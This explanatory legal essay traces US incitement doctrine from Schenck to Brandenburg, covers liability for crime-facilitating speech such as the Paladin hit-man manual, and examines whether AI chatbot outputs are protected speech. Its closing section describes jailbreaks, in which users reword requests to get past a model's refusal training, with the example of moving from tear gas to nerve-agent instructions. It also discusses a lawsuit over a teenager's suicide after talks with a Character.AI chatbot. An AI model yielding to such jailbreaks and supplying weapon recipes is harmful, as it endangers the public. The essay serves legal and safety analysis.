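# The clear and present danger test and restricting dangerous AI outputs as speech

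## From clear and present danger to imminent lawless action

When the US government may intervene if an AI system gives a user dangerous information, or if a company publishes a model that can, depends largely on the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts also apply it to the states. The government can still punish some speech, and American judges have argued for a century about how close the link between words and harm must be before it may do so.

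Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. announced the best-known early test, "clear and present danger," in 1919. The current test, "imminent lawless action," dates from 1969 and is much harder for a prosecutor to meet. Both grew out of prosecutions of political agitators: socialists, anarchists, Communists and a Ku Klux Klan leader. None of these defendants was on trial for handing out technical instructions, which matters when lawyers try to apply the tests to AI.

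### Schenck and the "bad tendency" rule

The clear and present danger test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Charles Schenck, general secretary of the Socialist Party, ran its headquarters in Philadelphia. In August 1917, a few months after the United States entered the First World War, the party's executive committee resolved to print 15,000 leaflets and mail them to men facing the draft. One side compared a conscript to a convict and blamed the draft on Wall Street. The other side, under the heading "Assert Your Rights," urged readers to oppose conscription. The leaflet proposed only peaceful steps, such as a petition to repeal the draft.

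Federal prosecutors charged Schenck and a fellow party official, Elizabeth Baer, under the Espionage Act of 1917, which made it a crime to obstruct recruiting or cause insubordination in the armed forces during a war. A jury convicted both, and the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed. Holmes, writing for the Court, conceded that in ordinary times the defendants would have been within their rights. But he thought a court had to ask whether the words, in the circumstances in which they were used, created a "clear and present danger" of bringing about "the substantive evils that Congress has a right to prevent." In wartime, obstruction of the draft was such an evil. The government did not have to show that anyone had refused to serve, because Holmes saw no reason why punishment should depend on the speaker's success.

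The same passage contains a line often misquoted as a rule that nobody may shout fire in a crowded theater. Holmes's example was a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic." The popular version adds the crowd and drops the word "falsely," which matters because a person who sees a real fire ought to shout. The line was an illustration, not a legal rule, but some variation of it has appeared in nearly 300 court opinions, according to the Freedom Forum's *Is It Illegal to Yell 'Fire' in a Crowded Theater?*. *Falsely Shouting Fire* (2024) recounts critics' objections that the line is misleading and justifies too narrow a view of free speech. The comparison with Schenck is poor because a theater audience has no time to check a false alarm, while a man who gets a leaflet in the mail can think it over and throw it away.

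Before 1919, American courts had mostly relied on the "bad tendency" rule from English common law, which let the government punish speech that tended to harm the public welfare, even if nobody could point to an actual danger. Holmes's phrase sounds more demanding, but at first it made little difference. Later that month the Court also unanimously upheld the convictions of Jacob Frohwerk, a newspaperman who had written against the war, and Eugene Debs, the Socialist leader, who had given a speech whose "natural and intended effect," in Holmes's words, was to obstruct recruiting. Many legal historians conclude that Holmes had not meant to replace the bad tendency rule.

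### How Holmes and Brandeis tightened the test

By November 1919 Holmes had changed his view. The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee had argued in an essay that "clear and present danger" protected far more speech than the old rule did, and Holmes adopted that reading in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The defendants were Russian immigrants sentenced to twenty years for circulating leaflets that opposed sending American troops to Russia and called for a general strike. Justice John Clarke's majority opinion rejected their free-speech defense by citing *Schenck*, then reasoned from what the leaflets were meant to provoke. The National Constitution Center, a Philadelphia museum that publishes excerpts from the case, is therefore generous in describing the majority as applying the clear and present danger test.

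Holmes, joined by Justice Louis Brandeis, accepted that the government could punish a speaker whose words caused, or were meant to cause, "a clear and imminent danger" of some serious evil coming about "forthwith." The words "imminent" and "forthwith" were new. Nobody could suppose, he added, that "a silly leaflet by an unknown man" posed an immediate danger to the war effort. He wanted such a close link between speech and harm because he thought people find the truth by letting ideas compete, so the government should interfere only when an emergency leaves no time for others to rebut bad ideas. His dissent would still have allowed punishment for either danger or intent, while the modern test requires both.

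The majority of the Court was not persuaded for some time. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), it upheld a conviction for publishing a revolutionary manifesto, despite no evidence that the manifesto had any effect. *Subsequent Punishment*, from the legal-information site Justia, explains that the majority held Holmes's test applied where a statute banned some act, such as obstructing the draft, and prosecutors used speech as evidence of that act. Where the legislature had itself declared a class of speech dangerous, the majority held, judges should almost always accept its decision.

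The Court was similarly deferential in *Whitney v. California* (1927), upholding Anita Whitney's conviction for helping to organize a branch of the Communist Party. Brandeis voted to affirm on narrow grounds, but his opinion, quoted at length in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California*, amounted to a dissent. He argued that a legislature could not create a danger by declaring one, and that a defendant must be free to show that no emergency existed. If there was time to answer a bad argument, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." Even an imminent harm would not justify suppression, in his view, if it was trivial, such as a trespass on open land.

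By the 1940s a majority of the Supreme Court had accepted the clear and present danger test. In *Bridges v. California* (1941), a case about published criticism of pending trials, Justice Hugo Black read the test to require an "extremely serious" evil and an "extremely high" degree of imminence. That standard would have made it hard to convict almost anyone for political advocacy, and it soon came under pressure during the Cold War.

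### Dennis and the discounted catastrophe

In 1948 the federal government indicted the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. Such prosecutions were hard to square with a strict reading of Holmes's test because, as the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University points out, few if any Communists were calling for violence right away. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court avoided this problem by having courts ask in each case whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies as much interference with speech as is needed to avoid the danger. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), four Supreme Court justices adopted this formula, and two more agreed that the convictions should stand.

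The formula can be written as a simple inequality. The government may act if:

*chance of the harm × size of the harm > cost to free speech of preventing it*

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a speaker urges a crowd to smash shop windows. There is an 80 percent chance that people will do it, and the damage would be 100 units, so the expected harm is 80 units. Now suppose a writer publishes an essay urging readers to release a deadly virus some day. There is only one chance in 100,000 that anyone ever will, but the damage would be 100 million units, so the expected harm is 1,000 units. If silencing either person would mean a loss of freedom worth 200 units, the government may punish the writer but not the speaker, even though the essay will almost certainly harm nobody.

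The example also shows where the formula is weak. If the chance of a release is one in a million instead of one in 100,000, the expected harm drops to 100 and the essayist goes free. Nobody can measure such small probabilities that precisely, so the outcome depends on how frightened the judge is. The judge, not the jury, decides because the plurality in *Dennis* held that the existence of the danger was a question of law. Chief Justice Fred Vinson admitted that the standard was "not a neat, mathematical formulary," but thought no better wording was available.

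Vinson openly gave up on immediacy, writing that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed." He also rejected a revolution's likelihood of success as the criterion, since even a doomed attempt would do great damage. The relevant probability was therefore that of an attempt, which is much higher than that of a successful revolution. Counting a failed attempt as a harm is reasonable, but it also made the convictions much easier to uphold, because the evidence of danger consisted largely of a disciplined organization, its doctrine and the tense state of the world.

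### Brandenburg and its three elements

The modern rule comes from the prosecution of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio who invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally on a farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, burning a cross. Only they and the news crew were present. In a speech, Brandenburg said that if the government kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken." Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000, and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

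The justices reversed the conviction in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in a short unsigned opinion. A state, they held, may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy meets three conditions:

- **Directed to.** The speaker must aim at inciting or producing lawless action. Carelessness about what listeners might do is not enough.
- **Imminent.** The lawless action must be about to happen.
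- **Likely.** The speech must be likely to bring that action about.

A prosecutor has to prove all three. The Court never asked whether Brandenburg's own speech met them. It threw out the conviction because Ohio's statute punished "mere advocacy," and neither the indictment nor the jury instructions had narrowed it to incitement.

The decision left the status of the older cases less clear than many summaries suggest. The Court overruled only *Whitney* by name. Its unsigned opinion does not mention *Schenck* or use the phrase "clear and present danger." Justice Abe Fortas had included a version of the old test in a draft, and Justice William Brennan removed it after Fortas resigned from the Court. The justices cited *Dennis* as support, explaining in a footnote that the Court had upheld the Smith Act because the Act already embodied the new principle. That explanation is hard to accept, since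 the *Dennis* plurality had said the government need not wait for the plot to mature. Black, concurring, did not take the citation as an endorsement of *Dennis*. Justice William O. Douglas wanted to abandon the clear and present danger test in every form, because judges had used it against threats that were "often loud but always puny."

*Schenck* and *Dennis* have not been formally overruled, but a prosecutor can no longer win with the reasoning in them. Schenck's leaflets, with their talk of petitions, would almost certainly be protected today. The National Constitution Center says *Brandenburg* "remains good law today." Many lawyers still say "clear and present danger" when they mean the 1969 *Brandenburg* test.

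Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court read the second element strictly. Gregory Hess had joined an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University, where 100 to 150 people blocked a street. As the sheriff cleared it, Hess said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later," or possibly "again." Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct, finding that he had meant to incite the crowd and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Hess had at worst advocated lawbreaking "at some indefinite future time" and had not addressed any particular person or group. A "tendency to lead to violence" was no longer enough to punish speech, which effectively ended the bad tendency rule.

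Justice William Rehnquist dissented, joined by two colleagues. He argued that a man shouting at an agitated crowd minutes after the police had moved it could well have meant something more or less immediate, and that the trial court was entitled to think so. His reading of the facts was plausible, which makes the decision stronger evidence of how strict the imminence requirement is. The crowd was still standing at the curbs, yet the majority treated "later" as too remote.

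*Brandenburg* reverses the outcomes for the two invented speakers. The state may punish the man who urges a crowd to smash windows if he means it and they are about to do it. It may not punish the essayist, because one chance in 100,000 is far from "likely" and "some day" is further off than Hess's "later." The test does not consider the size of the catastrophe. Cass Sunstein (2016), in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, observes that this is odd by the standards of other American regulation. An agency may regulate pollution when the benefits exceed the costs, but an official may not justify suppressing political speech on that ground, even when the benefits are much larger.

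### The dispute over imminence

Online speech raises doubts about whether the imminence requirement is still sensible. The danger from a speech at a rally passes when the crowd goes home, but a post stays up, and the rare reader who acts on it may do so months later and far away. Green (2019), in *Digitizing Brandenburg*, argues that judges cannot deal with this kind of harm if they measure imminence by time and distance. Green would have them ask instead how many causal steps separate the words from the violence, and whether the violence is ready to take place. On this view, an act can be imminent if it is certain to happen, even when its date is uncertain.

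Some lower courts have already moved in this direction. In a 1995 Montana decision that Green cites, the judge equated "imminent" harm with a highly predictable result. In a 1979 California case, the court found imminence where a speaker had offered a reward for killing or injuring American Nazis at an event five weeks away. Other critics would drop the imminence requirement altogether in some settings. Tiffany Komasara, in a 2002 comment that Green quotes, argued that imminence exists to justify stopping speech before violence breaks out, so it has no purpose in a civil suit over violence that has already happened. Sunstein has more limited doubts. He accepts that the strict test probably served the United States well from 1960 to 2001, but questions whether it still does for terrorist recruitment.

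Brandeis gave the classic reply in 1927, which is that delay is useful. If a harm is months away, other people have time to answer the speaker, and the police have time to find anyone who starts preparing a crime. Brandeis thought that a free society should ordinarily prevent crime through education and by punishing crimes, not by restricting speech. The internet does not obviously defeat this argument, since it speeds up replies as well as incitement. Under a causal test, judges would also again have to predict what distant audiences will do, which they did badly in 1919 and 1951.

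But the reply is much stronger for persuasion than for information. A counter-argument may talk a reader out of joining a terrorist group, but it doesn't make an accurate poison recipe any less effective. Policing still helps, but only if the police find the reader in time. The *Brandenburg* test was written for "advocacy," and *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a suit over a manual for contract killers, centered on whether the test covers instructions at all.

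### Other restrictions on speech

Incitement is one of a few narrow classes of speech that the government may punish outright. For most other restrictions, courts first ask why the law applies. A **content-based** law, such as a ban on publishing nerve-agent recipes, applies because of what someone says. A **content-neutral** law, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume, applies for some other reason.

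Most content-based laws have to pass **strict scrutiny**, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, so the dispute in such a case would be over the means. Content-neutral laws that burden speech face the milder **intermediate scrutiny**, under which the government needs an important interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The choice between the two often decides the case. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court applied the milder test and upheld O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest, reasoning that the government needed the cards to run the draft. In his *Brandenburg* concurrence, Douglas objected that prosecutors had charged O'Brien with burning the card and not with failing to have it when an official asked.

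A **prior restraint** is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. An order forbidding a company to post a file would be a prior restraint, but prosecuting the company after it posted the file would not. Justia notes that when the states ratified the First Amendment, the controversy over free expression was almost entirely about prior restraints, and Holmes acknowledged in *Schenck* that preventing them may have been the amendment's main purpose. Courts still regard them with particular suspicion, partly because the public never sees what was suppressed. Schenck, Dennis, Brandenburg and Hess all faced punishment after they had spoken, so their cases do not settle when the government may require a license to publish.

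## Instructions that help people commit crimes

*Brandenburg*'s three conditions suit speakers who try to persuade people to act, but they fit instruction manuals badly. A book on defeating burglar alarms may not urge anyone to burgle, and a reader may own it for ten years before using it. If courts applied the imminence requirement to such a book, its author would win nearly every time, however much the book helped burglars. Without that requirement, courts would need another way to tell guilty authors from innocent ones.

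This material is usually called **crime-facilitating speech**, meaning speech that gives someone information useful for committing a crime, whether or not it urges the crime. Much depends on who receives it. Suppose a locksmith knows how to open a common type of safe. If she argues at a public meeting that robbing banks is justified, that is advocacy, and *Brandenburg* protects her unless she is about to set off a robbery. If she explains the method to a man who has just told her he plans to rob his employer, she looks like an ordinary accomplice. The case is hardest when she posts the method on a website, where hobbyists, other locksmiths and burglars can all read it.

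### The murder manual

In 1983 the mail-order publisher Paladin Press released *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page guide to contract killing. *Hit Man Manual*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, reports sales of about 13,000 copies and mentions a belief that the pseudonymous author was a Florida woman who first wrote the book as a crime novel.

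One buyer, James Perry, killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland in March 1993. Horn's ex-husband had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million that Trevor had received in a settlement for paralyzing injuries. Perry followed the book closely, from finding a client to disposing of the weapon.

The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin agreed to stipulations, which are facts that both sides accept for the purposes of a case, so that the judge could rule on the First Amendment alone. It conceded that it had aimed its marketing at criminals and would-be criminals, that it had intended and known that they would use the book to plan murders for hire, and that it had helped Perry in particular. It argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway.

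The district court agreed. The judge reasoned that the book "merely teaches" how to carry out a killing, so it was protected advocacy, not incitement. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states, unanimously reversed. *Brandenburg* protects "mere abstract teaching" that violence is right or necessary. Writing for the panel in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Luttig (1997) concluded that the district judge had dropped the word "abstract" and so mistakenly extended the protection to lessons in technique.

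In the panel's view, Paladin was liable for the help it gave, not for any opinion it expressed, so it did not matter whether the murders were imminent. The MTSU entry is misleading here because it describes the court as placing the book among speech that prepares people for "imminent lawless action." Luttig had plenty of precedent for treating help given in words like any other help. Appeals courts had already rejected First Amendment defenses from a man who sold drug-making instructions by mail, from tax protesters who showed audiences how to file false returns, and from defendants who distributed a computer program for recording illegal bets.

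The appeals court's ruling relied heavily on the stipulations. The court accepted that the First Amendment might bar a suit against a publisher who merely knew, or could have foreseen, that some reader would misuse the information. It did not have to decide that question because Paladin had admitted that it intended criminal use. Paladin tried to qualify the admission by saying it had "intended" this only in the sense of knowing that some buyers would be criminals. The district judge allowed that qualification, but the appeals court did not.

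Luttig also argued that a jury could have found the intent without any admission. He pointed to the book's stated purpose, its enthusiastic promotion of murder, its sale through a catalogue that seemed aimed at criminals, and the lack of any lawful use that he found believable. A later court could treat this argument as unnecessary to the result, but at least one has followed similar reasoning. When the victims of an attempted contract killing sued Paladin in Oregon in 2001, the company did not repeat its stipulations, and the federal court still let the case go ahead because of the book's content and marketing. Paladin's insurer settled both suits, so no jury decided what the publisher had intended. Paladin agreed to stop selling the book, though MTSU notes that used copies are easy to find online.

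### Teaching someone who plans a crime

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), covers teaching or distributing information about how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph (2)(A) makes this a crime if the speaker *intends* someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence. Paragraph (2)(B) makes it a crime to teach a person while *knowing* that this person intends to use the information for such a crime, even if the speaker doesn't want any crime to happen.

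The first major test of paragraph (2)(B) was the prosecution of Christopher Arthur, who ran a North Carolina business that sold manuals and training for resisting a "tyrannical government." In 2020, after a fatal incident involving one of Arthur's customers, the FBI searched the customer's home and found six of the manuals and fourteen live pipe bombs that matched the designs in them. The FBI then sent Arthur an informant known as Buckshot, who said that federal firearms agents had visited his house and would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to fortify the house with explosives and other lethal traps.

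A jury convicted Arthur on all nine counts, most of them for illegal weapons found at his home. He received 25 years in prison. Twenty were for the teaching, to be served at the same time as his sentences on seven weapons counts, and five more were for a silencer with its serial number removed.

On appeal, Arthur argued that the statute was overbroad, meaning that it punished so much protected speech that courts should not enforce it against anyone. He did not claim that the First Amendment protected what he had told Buckshot. The Fourth Circuit rejected his argument by two votes to one in December 2025. Agee (2025), in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, relied on an exception for "speech integral to criminal conduct." The exception comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order against picketing meant to force a company into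 an illegal agreement. The exception is why the First Amendment does not protect extortion, perjury or solicitation, all of which people commit by speaking.

The majority compared Arthur to a man who hands finished explosives to a customer who has said he plans a murder. Nobody would doubt that the supplier had contributed to the crime, and the majority thought teaching the customer to make the explosives was no different. It conceded that ordinary aiding and abetting requires an intent to further the crime, while paragraph (2)(B) requires only knowledge of someone else's intent, but called this "a distinction without a difference."

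Judge Roger Gregory, dissenting, thought the distinction mattered a great deal. *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make*, a post by law professor Eugene Volokh on The Volokh Conspiracy, identifies this as Gregory's main complaint. Speakers know their own intentions but have to guess at their listeners', so a cautious speaker will keep quiet. The statute's wording makes the problem worse, because it covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part," the making or use of an explosive, and courts have counted even gasoline as an explosive. Gregory imagined a professor who is about to lecture on combustion and has received a threatening letter from someone likely to attend. The professor might be at risk, because prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a person deliberately avoided finding out the truth.

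The majority has the stronger argument about the professor, who would not actually know what the letter writer intended. Its claim that the student could not commit the crime "but for" the lesson is much less convincing. Gregory pointed out that the same information is often available in print and online. Buckshot, who was working for the FBI, was presumably never going to kill anyone, so Arthur's lesson did not make any murder possible.

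The decision is also narrower than the sentence suggests. Agee gave the example of an author who sends a bomb-making book to ten people and later hears from one of them that he plans to use it. The author has not violated paragraph (2)(B), because the author learned of the plan only after sending the book. The majority suggested, without deciding, that paragraph (2)(A) better fits publication to a wide audience. A prosecutor would then have to prove intent, which Paladin admitted.

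Five weeks later a different panel of the same court gave intent more weight. Days after the September 11 attacks, Ali Al-Timimi, a lecturer at an Islamic center in Virginia, had told a group of young men to join the mujahideen and train with Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group in Pakistan. A jury convicted him in 2005. In *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi*, Wynn (2026) threw out all the remaining convictions. The court agreed that speech that facilitates a crime need not meet the imminence requirement. But it quoted the Supreme Court's rule in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) that facilitation requires "an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act." Al-Timimi had given two of the men a few practical tips, such as carrying nothing suspicious and asking for a lawyer if stopped. The panel considered these too general to count as taking part in a crime.

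Wynn did not mention *Arthur*. The two decisions can be reconciled because Al-Timimi faced charges under the general law of solicitation and complicity, while Congress wrote paragraph (2)(B) to require less. Still, the language from *Hansen* is awkward for the *Arthur* majority, which found only one other appeals court that had considered a similar challenge. That court ruled in 1969, before *Brandenburg*, and addressed the point in one paragraph.

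### Stopping publication in advance

Paladin, Arthur and Al-Timimi all faced consequences after they had spoken. For the most dangerous information, the government may want a prior restraint instead.

The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication by a vote of six to three. Its unsigned opinion held only that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. The test usually associated with the case comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart would have allowed an injunction if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

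Most instructions would fail that test. A manual rarely causes damage directly, because a reader has to decide to use it, and the damage is rarely immediate or certain. White added that the government might still prosecute the newspapers after publication, so a publisher who avoids an injunction can still be punished.

Eight years later, a federal judge in Wisconsin decided he had found the exceptional case. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and authorizes injunctions against disclosing it.

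In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that barred a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work while the case continued. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

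Warren said that the case met Stewart's test, but his findings do not fit it well. He found that some country might speed up a long weapons program, and that harm is neither certain nor immediate. His reasoning is closer to the *Dennis* formula, in which a very large harm makes up for a low probability.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November.

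The decision is weak precedent. It was a temporary order by a single trial judge, whose rulings do not bind other courts, and the appeals court never ruled on whether he was right. It also relied on a statute specific to nuclear secrets, so it gives limited support to officials who have no comparable law, or to licensing rules for software and AI models. It is mainly useful as evidence that a judge who is frightened enough will stop a publication, even on a record as uncertain as this one.

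### Volokh's rule and the dual-use objection

The main attempt at a general rule is Volokh's long article *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). His starting point is that the First Amendment should normally protect such speech, because most of it also has lawful uses. He would allow the government to restrict it in three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely to use it for a crime.
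- The information has almost no lawful value to its audience, as with other people's passwords or credit card numbers.
- The information could lead to extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

The list does not include intent to help criminals as a separate ground for punishing publication to the public. Volokh argues that juries would have trouble distinguishing a publisher who wants readers to commit crimes from one who only knows that some will. The publisher's intent also doesn't change how dangerous the text is or how useful it is to innocent readers.

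Arthur would lose under this rule because he taught one man who had explained his plans. *Rice* is a closer case. Paladin sold to strangers, and a guide to killing individuals threatens far less harm than a plague, so the relatives would have had to show that the book had almost no lawful value. The rule would also protect many publishers whom prosecutors could charge under paragraph (2)(A), which depends on intent and covers ordinary explosives as well as weapons of mass destruction.

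All these approaches face the dual-use objection that the same facts serve chemists, novelists and police officers as well as criminals. The Horror Writers Association filed a brief in *Rice*, and news organizations warned that publishers would have to pay whenever someone copied a crime from a film or a newspaper. Luttig replied that the makers of such works do not intend to help anyone commit a crime, and that their legitimate purposes are usually obvious. This is a good answer for novelists and reporters, but for a technical reference book it protects the publisher without reducing the danger, since a poisoner can learn as much from a respectable toxicology text as from a malicious pamphlet.

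Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm addresses the danger directly, but the objection to restricting information is strongest in the cases it covers, because researchers trying to stop a plague need many of the same facts about a pathogen as someone trying to start one. Volokh accepts that drawback, and it is hard to see how a rule could avoid it without fully protecting recipes for mass killing. But a judge would still have to estimate how much a particular publication adds to what is already available. Gregory, citing a 1997 Justice Department report, noted that would-be bomb makers could find detailed instructions in legitimate reference books. While Warren's injunction was in force, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb design, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory.

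## Whether a dangerous AI output is protected speech

Paladin, Arthur and Al-Timimi were each taken to court over words they had chosen to publish or say. Nobody chooses a chatbot's words in quite the same way. The developer has usually never seen the answer, and the user asked because he did not know it. Scholars therefore disagree about whether the output is anyone's speech. If it is, most laws against dangerous outputs face strict scrutiny or the *Brandenburg* test; otherwise, the government has much more room to restrict them.

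### The argument for protection

The argument for protection has three premises: listeners have a right to information whatever its source, developers act as editors, and rules about outputs are content-based. Barthold (2026) defends all three in *AI + 1A*, written for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom.

The **listener's right** is an audience's First Amendment interest in receiving information. Barthold's best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Postal Service hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont challenged the law over his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court struck it down because it burdened his rights as a reader, not the Chinese publisher's rights. Barthold argues that the right to read a hostile government's magazine extends to a machine's answers.

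Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) against a argument regulators might make, that people have a right only to the information left after the government has regulated its source. In *Smith*, the Court sided with a Los Angeles bookseller convicted of possessing an obscene book. The law did not protect that book, but a bookseller who is liable for everything on his shelves will stock fewer books, so the public loses lawful ones too.

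The premise about editing rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned two state laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. A majority of the justices wrote that a company expresses itself when it curates a feed. Barthold admits that the ruling did not strictly require this passage, since the Court sent the cases back to the lower courts on another ground. He argues that AI developers make similar choices when they select training data and decide which requests a model should refuse. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, the public blamed Google, and Google changed the system.

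The premise about content is the least disputed. An official has to read a recipe to tell whether it is for a toxin or for bubble bath. Salib (2024) accepts this in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the main article against protection. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson also favored protection in a short 2023 essay. By Salib's account, they treat outputs as the creators' speech in many common cases. They also rely on the interests of users, who need a model's answers for research and for their own writing.

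The editorial argument is weakest for dangerous outputs. Barthold points out that developers don't want their models to give hacking instructions or help build illegal weapons, and he calls this an editorial choice. A law against such outputs would mostly require what developers already want, whereas the laws in *Moody* would have made companies carry posts they wanted to remove. When a user tricks a model into explaining how to build a weapon, the answer goes against the developer's choice.

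Relying on the listener's right avoids this problem, but it cannot protect a machine's text more than the same text written by a person. If the government may punish Arthur for teaching Buckshot to make explosives, then Buckshot had no right to receive that lesson.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that the output of a general-purpose model has no speaker with First Amendment rights. The developer isn't the speaker, because it builds the model to produce text on almost any subject, including opinions it would reject. A video game is different because its designer can tell a story through it, which is why the Supreme Court protected video games in 2011. The user isn't the speaker either, since people ask chatbots questions to get something other than their own thoughts. The model has no constitutional rights.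 A company's speech rights derive from those of its people, so it cannot claim protection for words that none of them said.

Salib would still limit what the government can do. He compares AI outputs to loudspeakers and to the speech of foreigners abroad, which are not protected themselves but are useful to people whose speech is. Laws restricting them burden protected speech only indirectly, so courts would apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard.

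Salib and Barthold therefore agree that readers have an interest in what a model produces, but they disagree about how much that interest should count when there is no protected speaker. *Lamont* supports Barthold's position, because the Court struck down a law that required readers only to return a card. But that law singled out political propaganda, and a court could reasonably give less weight to a reader's interest in a bomb recipe.

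Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, go further and argue that a model's output is not speech, so nobody can have a speech right to receive it. In their example, a black armband at a war protest is speech because the wearer means something by it, but scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not. They argue that a model means nothing by its output. They make an exception where a developer directs a model to produce a particular output. They would also apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on outputs, because these may affect what users go on to say.

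The law professor Alexander Tsesis takes a similar view in a November 2026 paper. According to the abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), scholars who stress the value of AI outputs to audiences pay too little attention to machines' lack of consciousness. Tsesis would let legislatures require human oversight of AI.

Some of the evidence in *Intentionally Unintentional* is out of date, including its claim that generative AI "cannot make significant innovations." But the legal argument does not depend on how capable a model is, because a very capable model could still lack intentions, and even if it had them, Atkinson and colleagues would protect only speech of human origin.

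Barthold's best reply is that the law has never required a person to choose every detail. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and a librarian does not know every opinion on the shelves. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a parade whose organizers had let in almost anyone who wanted to march. These comparisons help but are inexact. Pollock could look at a canvas before he exhibited it, and human authors wrote the library's books, but nobody at an AI company reads a typical answer before the user does.

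Another objection to the no-speech view, made in a post reproduced in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, is that Florida obviously could not ban ChatGPT from criticizing its governor. Salib and Atkinson and colleagues can agree, because shielding a governor from criticism is not an important government interest, so the ban would fail even intermediate scrutiny. The choice of test matters more for laws that have a serious purpose but imprecise boundaries, as most proposed safety rules do.

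### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One of the first courts to face the question left it unresolved. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. Her claims included wrongful death and product liability.

The defendants asked the federal court in the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. They compared the chatbot to characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Courthouse News reports that Character Technologies also cited earlier suits in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons.

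On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The quotation appears in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by FIRE, a free-speech group that supported an immediate appeal. Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to a language model. Barthold complains that Conway treated the concurrence as if it had settled that question.

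The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order. The title of Akin Gump's summary makes the ruling sound more final than it was. Conway held only that the defendants had not shown at that stage that chatbot output was speech, not that it is unprotected. Her order does not bind other judges.

### Why Salib thinks protection would defeat safety law

Salib mainly worries that if AI outputs were protected speech, only weak safety rules would be allowed. He argues that regulators have to test what a model produces, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough to write a law about them. They also have to act before the harm occurs, because a lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic and the company responsible could not pay for the damage.

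Salib argues that regulators would also need a "buffer zone" that lets the law respond to milder outputs as a sign that a model's safeguards are weak. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training. A model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison might, with a cleverer request, explain how to make the nerve agent VX.

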